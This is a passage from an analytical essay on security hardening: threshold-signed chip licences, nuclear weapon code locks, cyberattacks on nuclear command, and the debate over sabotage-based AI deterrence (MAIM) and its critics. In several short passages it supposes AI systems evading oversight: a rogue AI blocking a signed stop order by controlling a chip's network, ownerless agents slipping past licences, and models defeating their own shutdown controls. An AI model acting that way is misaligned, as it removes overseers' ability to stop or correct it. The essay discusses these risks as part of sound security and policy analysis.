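The alternative is a chip that runs until it receives a signed stop order. It would keep working if the licensing office were destroyed, which is better for the hospital. But an AI that controlled the machine's network connection could block the order. Licences that expire are more dependable against a rogue AI, because it couldn't forge a new one without the secret key, though they would cause more accidental shutdowns.

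### Who signs the licences?

If the US government held the only signing key, it could stop smuggled chips, a hostile ministry's chips and chips that a rogue AI had seized. It could also stop an ally's chips during a trade dispute. Anyone who took over the government in a coup would get the same power. A thief who copied the key could license smuggled chips without anyone noticing at first, but couldn't turn off other people's chips. If the thief destroyed the only copy, all the chips would eventually stop.

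If Nvidia held the key, political refusals to renew would probably be rarer, because the company makes money by keeping customers. It might also charge for each renewal. But American courts and officials can give Nvidia orders, so a Chinese ministry would have little reason to prefer this arrangement.

A third option is to split the power among several key-holders. Each chip would contain n public keys and accept a licence only if at least k of the n key-holders had signed it. For example, a licence might need signatures from any three of five key-holders: the US government, Nvidia, and the governments of Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea.

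A coup in Washington would give its leaders the American key and probably Nvidia's, since they could arrest the company's executives. They would still need one foreign government to sign to license any chips. A coup in Tokyo would give its leaders only one key.

A thief would need to steal three keys. If each has a 10% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are stolen is

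10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or just under 1%, compared with 10% for a single key. As with the copied records of an AI-run regime, the benefit would shrink sharply if one flaw exposed several keys.

A chip would stop only if at least three of the five holders refused to sign. Washington and Nvidia together couldn't cut off an ally, because the other three could still sign. They also couldn't cut off a dictator whom those three wanted to keep as a customer. This is good for countries that fear American pressure, but it also gives the US a reason to reject the arrangement.

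In general, k holders can license a chip and n − k + 1 can block it. For five holders, the options are:

| Signatures required | Keys a thief needs | Refusals that stop a chip | Lost keys that do no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The second and third columns always add up to six, so making theft harder also makes it easier for a few holders to cut everyone off. Adding holders helps guard against both. If any five of nine holders must sign, a thief has to get five keys, and it takes five holders refusing to sign to cut everyone off.

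None of this works if Nvidia alone can still sign updates to the software that checks the licences. Nvidia could remove the check, or a government could order it to, without asking the other four. The five would therefore have to approve those updates too, which would delay urgent security fixes.

Licences also wouldn't necessarily stop a self-sovereign agent. They apply to the chip, so the signers would keep renewing a cloud company's licences without knowing that one of its customers was an agent with no owner. A chip that inspected its own workload, as Petrie and colleagues propose, might detect the agent, but other customers would then have to let it inspect their private work.

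## Rival states: hardened command systems and data centres

Licensed chips would give one government a way to stop another's computers. But a state may not benefit from having this power over a rival, or from the rival's machines being easy to break into. Governments have had good reason to want excellent security for their rivals' nuclear weapons, and have sometimes helped to improve it.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

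Around 1960, American inspectors visited an airfield in Germany where a fighter plane stood ready with armed American nuclear weapons and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a rifle. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

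Engineers developed a better safeguard, the permissive action link, a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents it from arming until somebody enters a code from higher command. *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, 2007) describes it as essentially a switch in the firing circuit. Most of these switches disable themselves after a fixed number of wrong codes. If the code has six digits and the lock allows five tries (an invented number), a thief has a 5 in a million chance of guessing it. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, including those held by American forces as well as by allies (White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, 1962).

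A code lock on a nuclear weapon hardens it against the people who physically hold it and leaves control with whoever issues the codes. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory, but it couldn't use the weapons because Russia controlled the codes and the command system.

The United States wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, because a missile launched by a rogue Soviet officer would have killed as many Americans as one launched on orders from Moscow. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described American safeguards in a public speech in Michigan, partly so that the Soviets would hear about them. He explained the idea but not the design. It is unclear how much this mattered, since Soviet leaders already distrusted their generals and kept warheads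 under tight control. But the US gave up almost nothing by sharing the idea, because nobody in Washington was counting on being able to unlock a Soviet warhead.

### The argument over Pakistan

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that the Taliban would go looking for Pakistan's warheads, and they debated whether to offer Pakistan the locks. Sanger and Broad report that many of the government's nuclear experts were in favour. But a legal analysis found that supplying even protective equipment would break American law and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars help with other countries' nuclear weapons. Some officials also worried that the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American warheads. The Clinton administration had turned China down over the same worry in the early 1990s.

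Pakistan was suspicious too, because its officials thought American locks might contain a secret "kill switch". Chinese officials later had a similar suspicion about Nvidia's H20 chip. So the US spent almost $100 million on helicopters, night-vision goggles, nuclear detectors, fences and training. Pakistan often wouldn't show the Americans where it used the equipment, because that could have revealed where the weapons were. *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* points out that public descriptions of the programme are fragmentary, so outsiders can't easily judge the results either.

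Agnew, who had gone on to run Los Alamos, thought the refusal was a mistake. "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this," he told the New York Times, and he included Iran. He wanted to ensure that nobody could use a weapon without proper authorisation.

One objection is that a promise of help makes building a bomb more attractive. According to the Carnegie Endowment (1999), Washington feared that assistance would undermine the treaty's credibility. But *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (Feaver and Niou, 1996) points out that if countries are denied critical materials, those that defy the ban are more likely to end up with unsafe arsenals. The case for helping is therefore strongest when a country clearly won't disarm, and by 2001 the Bush administration had given up hope that Pakistan would disarm.

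Better locks can also change how an army handles its weapons. The US military resisted them at first, then accepted them partly because it could spread locked weapons over more bases in a crisis without losing control. If Pakistan had done the same, having more weapons on the road would have offset some of the safety gained from the locks.

Locks also would not have settled who should hold the codes. Lewis (2007), in *No PALs For Paks*, recalls a friend's article arguing that Pakistan's 1999 coup, which brought General Pervez Musharraf to power, showed the need to declassify basic information about the locks. Locks can stop a thief or a disobedient colonel, but a general who takes over the government gets the codes as well. The argument for helping Pakistan was that its weapons would be safer under Musharraf than under no one's clear control, which seems right.

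### How hacking nuclear command can start a war

A nuclear command system includes the satellites and radars that warn of an attack, and the links that carry a leader's orders to the missiles. A state that could secretly disable a rival's system might hope to win a crisis, or to save its own cities if war came. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay argued in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017) that the secrecy makes this dangerous. Nuclear deterrence works best when each side knows what the other can do, but a hack usually works only while the victim doesn't know about it.

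In a simple bargaining model, states A and B dispute something worth 100 units to each, and a war would cost each side 20. Both think A has a 50% chance of winning, so each expects 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting. Any deal that gives A between 30 and 70 units, and B the rest, would therefore leave both better off than war.

Now A hacks B's command system and puts its chance of winning at 95%. It expects 95 − 20 = 75 from a war and won't settle for less. B knows nothing of the hack and still offers at most 70, so they fight. If B believed in the hack, it would give way, but A can't prove the hack works without helping B to repair the system, and then A's advantage is gone. (The costs of a nuclear war would be far higher than 20, which normally makes a deal easier. The trouble is that a leader who thinks the hack will prevent retaliation may expect to escape most of them.)

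Gartzke and Lindsay describe Canopy Wing, a US programme in the 1980s that looked for ways to disrupt Soviet command in wartime. An American spying for East Germany passed on details, which let the Soviet side work on countermeasures. The US might then have gone into a crisis relying on an advantage it no longer had.

B may also discover the intruder. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment argued that a state that finds malware in its nuclear command system may be unable to tell whether it is meant for spying or for attack. Many of the satellites and communication links also serve conventional forces, so a hacker might break into them for reasons unrelated to nuclear war. But the victim could fear that it was about to lose the ability to retaliate. It might then launch early, or give local commanders the authority to fire, which would make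 an unauthorised launch more likely.

Malware can also break things its makers meant to leave alone. Nuclear command systems have had alarming faults even without being hacked. In June 1980 a faulty 46-cent computer chip made American warning systems falsely show a Soviet attack. In October 2010 an Air Force base in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 nuclear missiles for close to an hour because of a badly installed circuit card. There was no crisis at the time, but if there had been one and officers had found foreign code in the system, they might have suspected sabotage before a hardware fault.

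These are the strongest reasons to welcome an adversary's hardening. A better-protected Russian command system makes Americans safer even if they think Russia's government is terrible, because they mostly need its weapons not to go off by mistake or be launched in a panic.

The case against hardened command systems in rival states is that hacking them might save a city. This would help little against a large arsenal. If Russia launched 1,500 warheads and a hack stopped 90% of them, 150 would still be on their way. North Korea has perhaps 50, so the same hack would leave five and spare the people in the other 45 places. But a hack might also disarm a small arsenal completely, so its owner has the most reason to panic. Whether to keep such a hack ready depends on how likely one thinks North Korea is to attack deliberately, and outsiders know very little about that.

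### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some people think that peace between states developing advanced AI depends instead on each being able to wreck the other's machines. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if China were close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work, the US would have a reason to sabotage the project first. China might keep control of the system and use it to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it, which could be worse. China would have the same reason to sabotage an American project. If both governments expect sabotage, neither should try to build superintelligence.

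The threat comes as a ladder, so that each side has a chance to back down before the next step:

- spying on the rival's project
- covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run so that the model comes out worse
- open cyberattacks, for example on the power supply or cooling
- physical attacks on data centres
- wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI

Hendrycks and colleagues don't want states to fortify their data centres against all this. They compare doing so to missile defence. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the US and the Soviet Union strictly limited such defences, because a country that thought it could stop a retaliatory attack might be more willing to start a war. They also doubt that anyone could make an AI project secure against a superpower.

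### What hardening does to the threat

Suppose a government isolates its main training cluster from the internet, vets the staff and runs the machines on verified software. Its rival can no longer see much of what happens inside or secretly tamper with it. The rival can still attack power stations and the electricity grid, so the government builds generators on the site. The rival can then still attack the site with drones and missiles, so the government moves the chips into a mountain.

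Even then, a rival could disrupt the project. A data centre that draws a gigawatt of electricity gives off a gigawatt of heat, and it needs equipment on the surface to remove that heat. Bombing the equipment would force the chips to shut down without hitting them. But the government could repair it, so the rival might have to keep bombing, or threaten something else the government cares about.

How much this matters depends on how certain the sabotage has to be. Let V be what the government expects to gain from finishing the project, K what it loses if sabotage stops it, and p the chance that sabotage does. The government goes ahead if

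(1 − p)V > pK

so the threat deters it only if

p > V / (V + K)

If V is 100 and K is 10, sabotage has to succeed more than 91% of the time. Suppose cyberattacks would stop the project with a probability of 0.8, and bombing would stop it with a probability of 0.6 if they failed. Together they succeed with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.8)(1 − 0.6) = 0.92

which is just enough. If hardening cuts the first number to 0.2, the total falls to 0.68, and the threat no longer works. To get it back to 0.92, the rival needs bombs that succeed 90% of the time instead of 60%. It would have to buy more weapons and plan to use them sooner. A mountain that cuts the chance for bombing to 0.2 as well leaves a total of only 0.36.

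The numbers are invented, but they show why software security alone could make a crisis more violent. Such security removes the options that a state could use secretly and later deny, and leaves the ones that kill people. The construction period may be the most dangerous, because a rival that sees a mountain being hollowed out knows that its threat will soon stop working and has a reason to attack before the site is finished.

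### The critics

Many critics think the threat wouldn't work even against ordinary data centres. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence altogether, checks it against the theory of deterrence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions:

1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The other side can see when somebody crosses it.
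3. It can explain clearly where the line is.
4. It is believably able to carry out its threat.
5. It is believably willing to.
6. The threatened cost is greater than the possible gain.
7. The state being threatened responds to costs and benefits.

Hendrycks suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. He thought this would take months to lead to superintelligence and that spies would be able to see it happening. MIRI objects that the process might go too fast for anyone to respond. Research also becomes more automated gradually, so a state can keep advancing without ever doing anything that clearly justifies an attack.

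MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, and can return to one saved before the damage. Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If similar malware destroyed 11% of a project's chips, a training run planned for 12 months would take about 13.5 months. That delay would matter in a close race, but it would hardly deter a government that expected to dominate the world.

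The forecaster Peter Wildeford made a related criticism in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). In a nuclear standoff, each side can be fairly sure that an attack would bring a devastating reply, but a state that sabotages a rival's AI project can't be sure when to strike, whether the strike will work or how soon the rival will recover.

Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that foreign governments would have to judge a project by things like its chips and buildings, which don't show how good its methods are. A government could miss a breakthrough or bomb a project that wasn't close to one. Hardening makes this worse, because a network that shuts out saboteurs also shuts out spies. Inspections could help, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this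 circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

RAND researchers doubt that the physical threat is credible either. In Michael Mazarr's summary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that neither the US nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. The researchers feared that trying to rely on such threats would produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". This argument is less convincing if the most advanced training needs only a few enormous sites, but a government worried about sabotage would have good reason to spread the work out.

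Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to their critics in September 2025, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that deterrence doesn't need perfect information or a guarantee of success, since a government may hold back if it merely thinks sabotage is likely. Vague red lines have worked before. For instance, the US has never said exactly what it would do if China attacked Taiwan. States that feel threatened by a rival's AI will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a doctrine about it.

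The last point is persuasive as a prediction, but it does less to show that the threat would keep the peace, because a government that considers sabotage and decides it probably won't work may build faster instead. The strength of the reply about uncertainty depends on the stakes. In the example above, a 68% chance of sabotage isn't enough to deter when V is 100, but it would be if V were 20, because the threshold would then be 67%. Deterrence by sabotage therefore looks most plausible for projects that promise a modest advantage, and least plausible for the bid for total dominance that it is meant to prevent.

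### Resilience and the Rideout strategy

RAND's alternative is to make AI systems harder to attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM, which would keep the peace by threatening to attack first, reverses the lesson of the Cold War. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to destroy the other's weapons in a first strike. Missiles in concrete silos and on submarines would survive to retaliate, so attacking first was pointless.

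Mazarr wants the US to hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure, harden the rest and build in spares. He would combine this with better intelligence on Chinese AI, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the developments that made the nuclear rivalry more stable. In nuclear planning, a force that can "ride out" an attack doesn't have to launch at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy is to make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, not to win or slow the race to advanced AI. Mueller and Mazarr also co-wrote the earlier critique of MAIM, so these three papers are closer to one school of thought than to three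 separate opinions.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a fortified data centre to missile defence, which could let its owner attack without fear of retaliation, whereas Mazarr compares it to a missile silo, which lets its owner wait instead of striking first. Mazarr's comparison depends on his view of how superintelligence will arrive. He expects it to come through many small steps, unevenly across different fields, and to take years to turn into military power. No single data centre would then be worth a war, and protecting one would only remove a temptation to attack it. But if one project could suddenly produce a decisive weapon, a fortified data centre would protect that weapon until it was ready, and promises not to attack would be hard to keep.

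### How secure should an AI laboratory be?

Hendrycks and colleagues think laboratories should keep criminals and terrorists from stealing their models, but that governments should agree not to fortify data centres against each other. RAND's strategists would instead harden and disperse data centres. MIRI wants to set the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, so that other countries could see a violation and stop it before the AI became dangerous. If countries agreed to this, building a data centre inside a mountain would look like preparation to break the agreement.

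No one can yet protect a system completely from a major state. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, defined five security levels, the highest meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. It concluded that no laboratory could yet reach that level, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who visited data centres with intelligence officials and special-operations veterans, are also pessimistic. Their report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), warns that an American project built from existing supply chains could contain Chinese spying or sabotage devices from the start. The most advanced chips come largely from Taiwan, and moving production to the US would take years. Verified software wouldn't help much if somebody had altered the hardware at the factory. In *Securing Superintelligence*,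 an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, they conclude that perfect security is practically impossible, and that the US also needs to deter attacks through heavier consequences for attackers and easier detection. Using threats to protect a project in this way is a more ordinary form of deterrence than MAIM, which uses them to stop one.

Attackers can exploit these weaknesses whether or not strategists want them to, so the choice in the next few years is how much to harden. Some hardening appeals to nearly everyone in this debate, since no government gains if a terrorist group steals a model that can help make a pathogen.

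### Dangerous when it works or when it fails

If a rival intends to use nuclear weapons only to retaliate, its nuclear command system is most dangerous when it fails, because a false alarm or a disobedient officer could start a war. Hackers make such failures more likely, so both countries benefit from keeping them out. By contrast, an AI project meant to dominate other countries is dangerous to them when it works as intended, so keeping saboteurs out preserves the threat.

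The distinction depends on the controller's intentions, which outsiders can misjudge. A government planning a surprise nuclear attack also needs a command system that works. An AI project can be dangerous both when it works as intended and when it doesn't. Someone who secretly tampers with a training run to make the model useless might instead produce a capable model with goals that nobody chose.

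Even within one data centre, a rival may want some parts to be secure and others not. China has good reason to want American laboratories to protect their model weights from terrorists and their shutdown controls from the models. It has much less reason to want an American training run that it can't disrupt. But the weights and the training run are usually on the same machines, under the same administrators, so fixing the flaws a terrorist could use to copy the weights will often also fix the ones Chinese intelligence would use to ruin the run.

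## Is hardening defensive whoever uses it?

Engineers usually call hardening defensive, and they mean it as praise. A laboratory that patches its training cluster will say it is only defending itself, while a rival government may think the same patch protects an attempt to dominate it. Both could be right, because people use "defensive" for at least four different claims:

- Hardening can't itself injure anyone.
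- It makes a system cheaper to hold than to take.
- It lowers total harm when everyone has it.
- It helps the side in the right.

The claims near the top of the list are easier to check without knowing who the user is, but they are also less useful for judging whether hardening is good.

### Protection that can't injure anyone

Diplomats at the disarmament conferences between the world wars argued over which weapons were defensive. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why the distinction matters. The security dilemma is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but a navy large enough to protect Britain's trade could also raid other countries' coasts, whatever the British intended. The dilemma would almost disappear if states could protect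 themselves with weapons that were no use for attacking.

Jervis considers a weapon purely defensive if it can keep an enemy out of one's territory but can't be used to enter the enemy's, as with a fort. Most hardening passes this test, since a patch on a hospital's server can't be used to break into anyone else's. Jervis also thought that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, and zero-days depend on surprise. It is therefore much easier to tell an exploit from the patch that blocks it than to tell a tank meant for invasion from a tank meant to stop one.

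Applying this test doesn't require knowing who owns the server. But people seldom use protection by itself. Jervis points out that criminals can wear bulletproof vests too, and that Egypt couldn't have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles covering the battlefield. In 1936 Germany's foreign minister predicted that Central European countries would rethink their foreign policies once German forts kept the French army out. Though the forts couldn't invade anyone, they would let Germany threaten its eastern neighbours with less fear of France. Similarly, LockBit's administrator patched his servers after the police raid, and the gang went on extorting its victims with that protection in place.

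The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga thought that whether a weapon was offensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that some things were clearly on one side of the line even if nobody could draw it exactly. An article from the Cato Institute takes a view like Madariaga's about computers, calling the terms "offensive" and "defensive" "virtually useless for research". Under the American policy of "defend forward", for instance, defensive operations can involve moves that look like attacks. This is a good objection to dividing military operations into offensive and defensive, but a weaker one to separating patches from exploits, because fixing your own router doesn't involve anyone else's network.

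### Cheaper to hold than to take

The offence–defence balance compares the cost of a successful attack with the cost of preventing one. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes an example in which a state has to spend $3 million to defeat one that has spent $1 million on defence, which makes the balance 3:1. Suppose that protecting a police database and breaking into it each cost $1 million, and that better software raises the cost of breaking in to $3 million. The balance moves from 1:1 to 3:1, as it would if the database belonged to a hospital.

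So this claim depends on who is attacking and what they want, not on whether the controller is good or bad. A gang looking for any hospital that will pay faces very different obstacles from a spy who wants one laboratory's model weights.

The political scientist Jack Levy complained in 1984 that writers had used "the balance" to mean the ease of conquest, the features of weapons, the cost of armies and the incentive to strike first, among other things, which he thought made it too vague for theory. Other critics say that leaders misjudge the balance. Before 1914, for example, most expected attackers to win quickly, but trenches and machine guns stopped the attackers. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, finds many of the standard criticisms unpersuasive. But he, who came up with the 3:1 example, also wants scholars to stop looking for a single balance and accept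 that there are several, for the world, for regions and for pairs of states.

This seems the right way to keep the idea usable for computers. The balance between phones and spyware can shift towards the phone's owner without changing the balance between office workers and fake emails. *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) similarly concludes that AI has no single effect on the balance, because attackers and defenders have too many different goals.

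When defence is easier than attack, invaders can also hold what they have taken more easily. Jervis gives the example of the First World War, when the German army occupied part of France and the strength of the defence made it very hard for Britain and France to push it out. He adds that this happens only when an attacker can build good defences quickly. Defences that take years of peacetime work don't help a recent invader. Software defences are quick to install. When the Conficker worm infected a computer, it closed the hole it had come through, and an intruder can install a free, verified library as easily as the owner can.

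### When more spending helps attackers first

The balance can also change simply because both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe show this for zero-days with a simple model. A program has N flaws. An attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The defender fixes everything it finds, so the attacker is left with an average of

A × (N − D) / N

If an attacker and a defender put the same effort into searching a program with 100 flaws, and each finds 10, the attacker is left with 10 × 90 / 100 = 9 working zero-days. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. But if each finds 90, the attacker is back down to 9, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none. More effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two mostly find different flaws, but later helps the defender, who has by then missed few of them.

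The model assumes that programmers add no new flaws while defenders search for existing ones. In practice they do, so defenders reach the good end of the curve only if they find flaws faster than new code introduces them. However, different AI tools may tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that such overlap favours the defender. The rise in exploited zero-days that Google counted in 2026 fits the rising half of the curve, but one year's increase could have other causes.

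Missile defence probably never reaches the stage where growth on both sides favours the defender. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its target, and every missile that gets through hits. If ten missiles face ten interceptors, an average of two get through. If 100 face 100, an average of 20 do. Doubling both forces doubles the damage. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders could avoid this only by filling the sky so densely that nothing could pass, and their interceptors would start getting in each other's way first. Fake emails that trick staff into giving up passwords resemble missiles more than zero-days. A filter that stops 99% of them lets through one in a batch of 100 and 100 in a batch of 10,000, and the defender has no finite list of possible emails to work through.

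The "defender" in the zero-day model is everyone who wants the flaws fixed. For a widely used web server, that includes hospitals, secret police and criminal gangs that run it. The "attacker" can include a dissident's friends. If AI pushes the software past the model's peak, everyone who runs it becomes safer.

Defenders would still have to install the fixes. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, object that many defenders don't invest in security, although the argument about rising investment assumes they do. A British government survey found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 19% had trained any staff in security in the past year. For businesses that don't take such steps, attackers' efforts may rise while their own hardly change, which is bad for the defender at any point on the curve.

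### Less harm when everyone has it

People who call hardening defensive often mean that the world would be safer if everybody did it. To judge this, one needs to know roughly what the users are like as a group, but not who each one is. Fixing a program that protects 10,000 clinics and one secret police force probably does much more good than harm. That reasoning doesn't apply to a program that only the secret police use.

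Missile defence is the standard counterexample. Suppose two hostile states have 1,000 nuclear missiles each, and each has a shield that stops 90% of incoming missiles. If one state attacks first and destroys 900 of the other's missiles on the ground, the other can fire back only 100, and the attacker's shield lets through 10. If it waits and the other state fires all 1,000, its shield lets through 100. The shield is therefore much more useful to whichever state attacks first. Both governments know this, so both have a reason to attack first in a crisis.

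With hardened missile silos instead of shields, a first strike would destroy only 300 missiles. The other side could still fire 700 in return, so attacking first would be suicidal. Jervis therefore classes silo hardening as purely defensive and city defences as predominantly offensive, although both only protect things from incoming warheads.

Something similar could happen with power grids, because a state whose grid nobody can hack has less to fear from hacking another state's. In Jervis's phrase, it leaves others with "few hostages for its good behavior". How much this matters depends on whether fear of being hacked in return restrains governments now. That fear doesn't stop them spying on each other, though it may do more to stop them causing blackouts. If every grid became that secure, the danger would mostly go away, because there would be no easy targets. The danger is greatest when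 one country secures its grid well before the others.

Moving only partway towards strong defence can also be worse than not starting. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Both do best when defence is much stronger than offence, since they can keep the peace with few arms. They do worst when the balance is in between, because they need large forces to deter an attack and any war that comes is also large. When offence is very strong, war is likely but tends to be short and less destructive. The model covers armies, so it is only weak evidence about computers. In both this model and the zero-day model, progress towards strong defence can make things worse for a while, although the two aren't fully independent because Allan Dafoe worked on both.

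The figures for total harm are poor, but they allow a rough comparison. Lohn cites estimates that cyberattacks cause trillions of dollars in losses every year, on top of the hundreds of billions that people spend on security. If hardening prevented 1% of a $1 trillion loss, it would save $10 billion a year. The unpaid ransoms in the Hive case and the money seized in the EncroChat case come to about a ninth of that, so hardening would have to prevent roughly nine such pairs of police operations every year to cancel out the saving.

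The comparison leaves out most of what matters about the Belarusian leaks, which were never about money, and global estimates of cybercrime are very rough. Still, the comparison makes it hard to believe that hardening shared software does more harm than good.

### Helping the side in the right

A French foreign minister told an interwar conference that the only way to tell whether arms were defensive was to examine a country's intentions. If "defensive" means helping the side in the right, he was correct, and nobody can call hardening defensive without knowing who is using it and for what. Even knowing who the user is may not be enough. ByPol was right about torture in Belarus, but hardening its face-recognition system would protect both its witnesses and its unsupervised searches.

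Few engineers want to make such judgements about a patch, but Rogaway (2015), in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, told fellow cryptographers that they couldn't avoid it. He argued that cryptography "rearranges power: it configures who can do what, from what", so it is political even if its practitioners see it as a set of puzzles. He was speaking two years after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance. Rogaway thought his field had failed because ordinary people had so little privacy when they communicated, and he wanted cryptographers to work on resisting mass surveillance.

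He distinguishes overt politics, such as signing a manifesto, from implicit politics, which means changing who has power as a by-product of technical work. The physicists who built nuclear weapons would have had an immense political effect even if they had never voted. He therefore wants people to ask whom each technology helps and whom it harms. He admits that this can be impossible to foresee, and that sorting uses into good and bad can be so subjective that it is meaningless, but he still expects engineers to decide what they will and won't work on.

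Hardening can be neutral and still shift power. A lock works equally well for anyone who owns a door, but it moves power from people without keys to people with them. Whether this spreads power out or concentrates it depends on how many people have keys. Encrypting phone calls takes power from a few agencies that can tap lines and gives some to billions of callers. Encrypting a secret police database may use the same mathematics, but it takes power from everyone who might have got in and leaves it with a handful of officers.

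An engineer can count the key-holders without judging anyone's motives, and the count favours work on phones and messaging over work on tools that only governments would buy. It doesn't settle who is in the right, since a large mob can be wrong and a small clinic's files deserve protection. Even for phones and messaging, the evidence is mixed. Rosenbloom, in *Cryptography and Collective Power*, drew on dozens of studies of grassroots organising and found that cryptography had sometimes helped organisers and sometimes hindered them.

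### When both sides gain

A simpler question is whether each side in a conflict would be better off, by its own lights, if everyone's systems became harder to break into. Let L be what a side loses to other people's intrusions and G what it gains from its own. (This L is one side's losses, and has nothing to do with the L set against B earlier.) Intrusions leave the side with G − L overall. If hardening cuts everyone's chance of breaking in by a fraction d, both amounts shrink and the side is left with (1 − d)(G − L). The improvement is

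d(L − G)

As an illustration, suppose general hardening reduces both a side's losses to intruders (L) and its gains from intruding (G) by a fraction d = 0.3. A side with L = 100 and G = 40 is better off by 0.3 × 60 = 18, while a side with L = 40 and G = 70 is worse off by 0.3 × 30 = 9. A side therefore benefits from general hardening when it loses more to intruders than it gains from intruding, and both sides benefit when this is true of both.

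Both sides can gain from hardening only because intrusions destroy value as well as moving it from the victim to the intruder. If intrusions only moved value, each side's G would be the other's L, and whatever one side gained from hardening the other would lose. Suppose the two sides above face only each other. The first loses 100, of which the second gets 70 and the other 30 is destroyed. The second loses 40, and the first gets all of it. Hardening then gains the pair 18 − 9 = 9, which is d times the 30 that was being destroyed, even though it leaves the second side worse off.

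Both sides will want hardening only if hacking costs victims much more than it gains intruders, and if the two sides' losses are not too lopsided. Suppose intruders gain only 40% of what their victims lose, and hardening stops 30% of the hacking on both sides. If one side loses 100 and the other 60, the first gains 0.3 × (100 − 24) = 22.8 from hardening and the second gains 0.3 × (60 − 40) = 6. If the second side loses only 30, hardening leaves it 3 worse off, because it was gaining 40 from its own hacking. Ransomware is very wasteful, since a hospital that can't treat patients loses far more than the gang collects. Hacking nuclear command systems risks even greater waste, so governments have the same reason to want a rival's systems secure as they had to want locks on its warheads. Quiet spying wastes less, which may be why no government offers to give it up.

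The formula also applies only if hardening cuts every intruder's chances equally. If hardening cuts the chance of breaking into the first side's systems by d₁ and into the second's by d₂, the first side's net gain is d₁L − d₂G. With L = 100 and G = 40, the first side gains 6 if d₁ is 0.3 and d₂ is 0.6. But if the first side is slow to install fixes and d₁ is only 0.1, it loses 14. A country whose clinics are careless about security could be in this position against a well-run intelligence service.

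Whose gains ought to count is a separate question. A police force that can no longer read dissidents' messages has lost something it valued, and the sum includes that loss. Anyone who thinks it shouldn't count has to judge which side is in the right.

### Do malicious intruders lose more than defenders?

Supporters of hardening can reply that the typical d, L and G favour good controllers. One version of this reply is that malicious intruders need many weak targets, while defenders need only a few. This is true of a botnet, or of a rogue AI trying to run on thousands of computers, but it has been less true of extortion gangs.

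If 1,000 clinics are vulnerable and a gang has enough skilled staff to attack 50 a year, the gang can still find 50 victims after 900 clinics install a fix, though it loses some of the richer ones. Its number of victims falls only once more than 950 clinics have installed the fix. A group trying to copy one particular police database loses its only target as soon as the police install the same fix. Murphy and Stone think something like this has been the real situation, because attackers have been short of skilled people, not weak targets.

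AI removes that shortage. If a gang's AI agents can attack all 1,000 clinics, the gang loses a potential victim every time a clinic patches its systems. The reply was therefore fairly weak when attacks needed experts, but it gets stronger as attacks become cheap.

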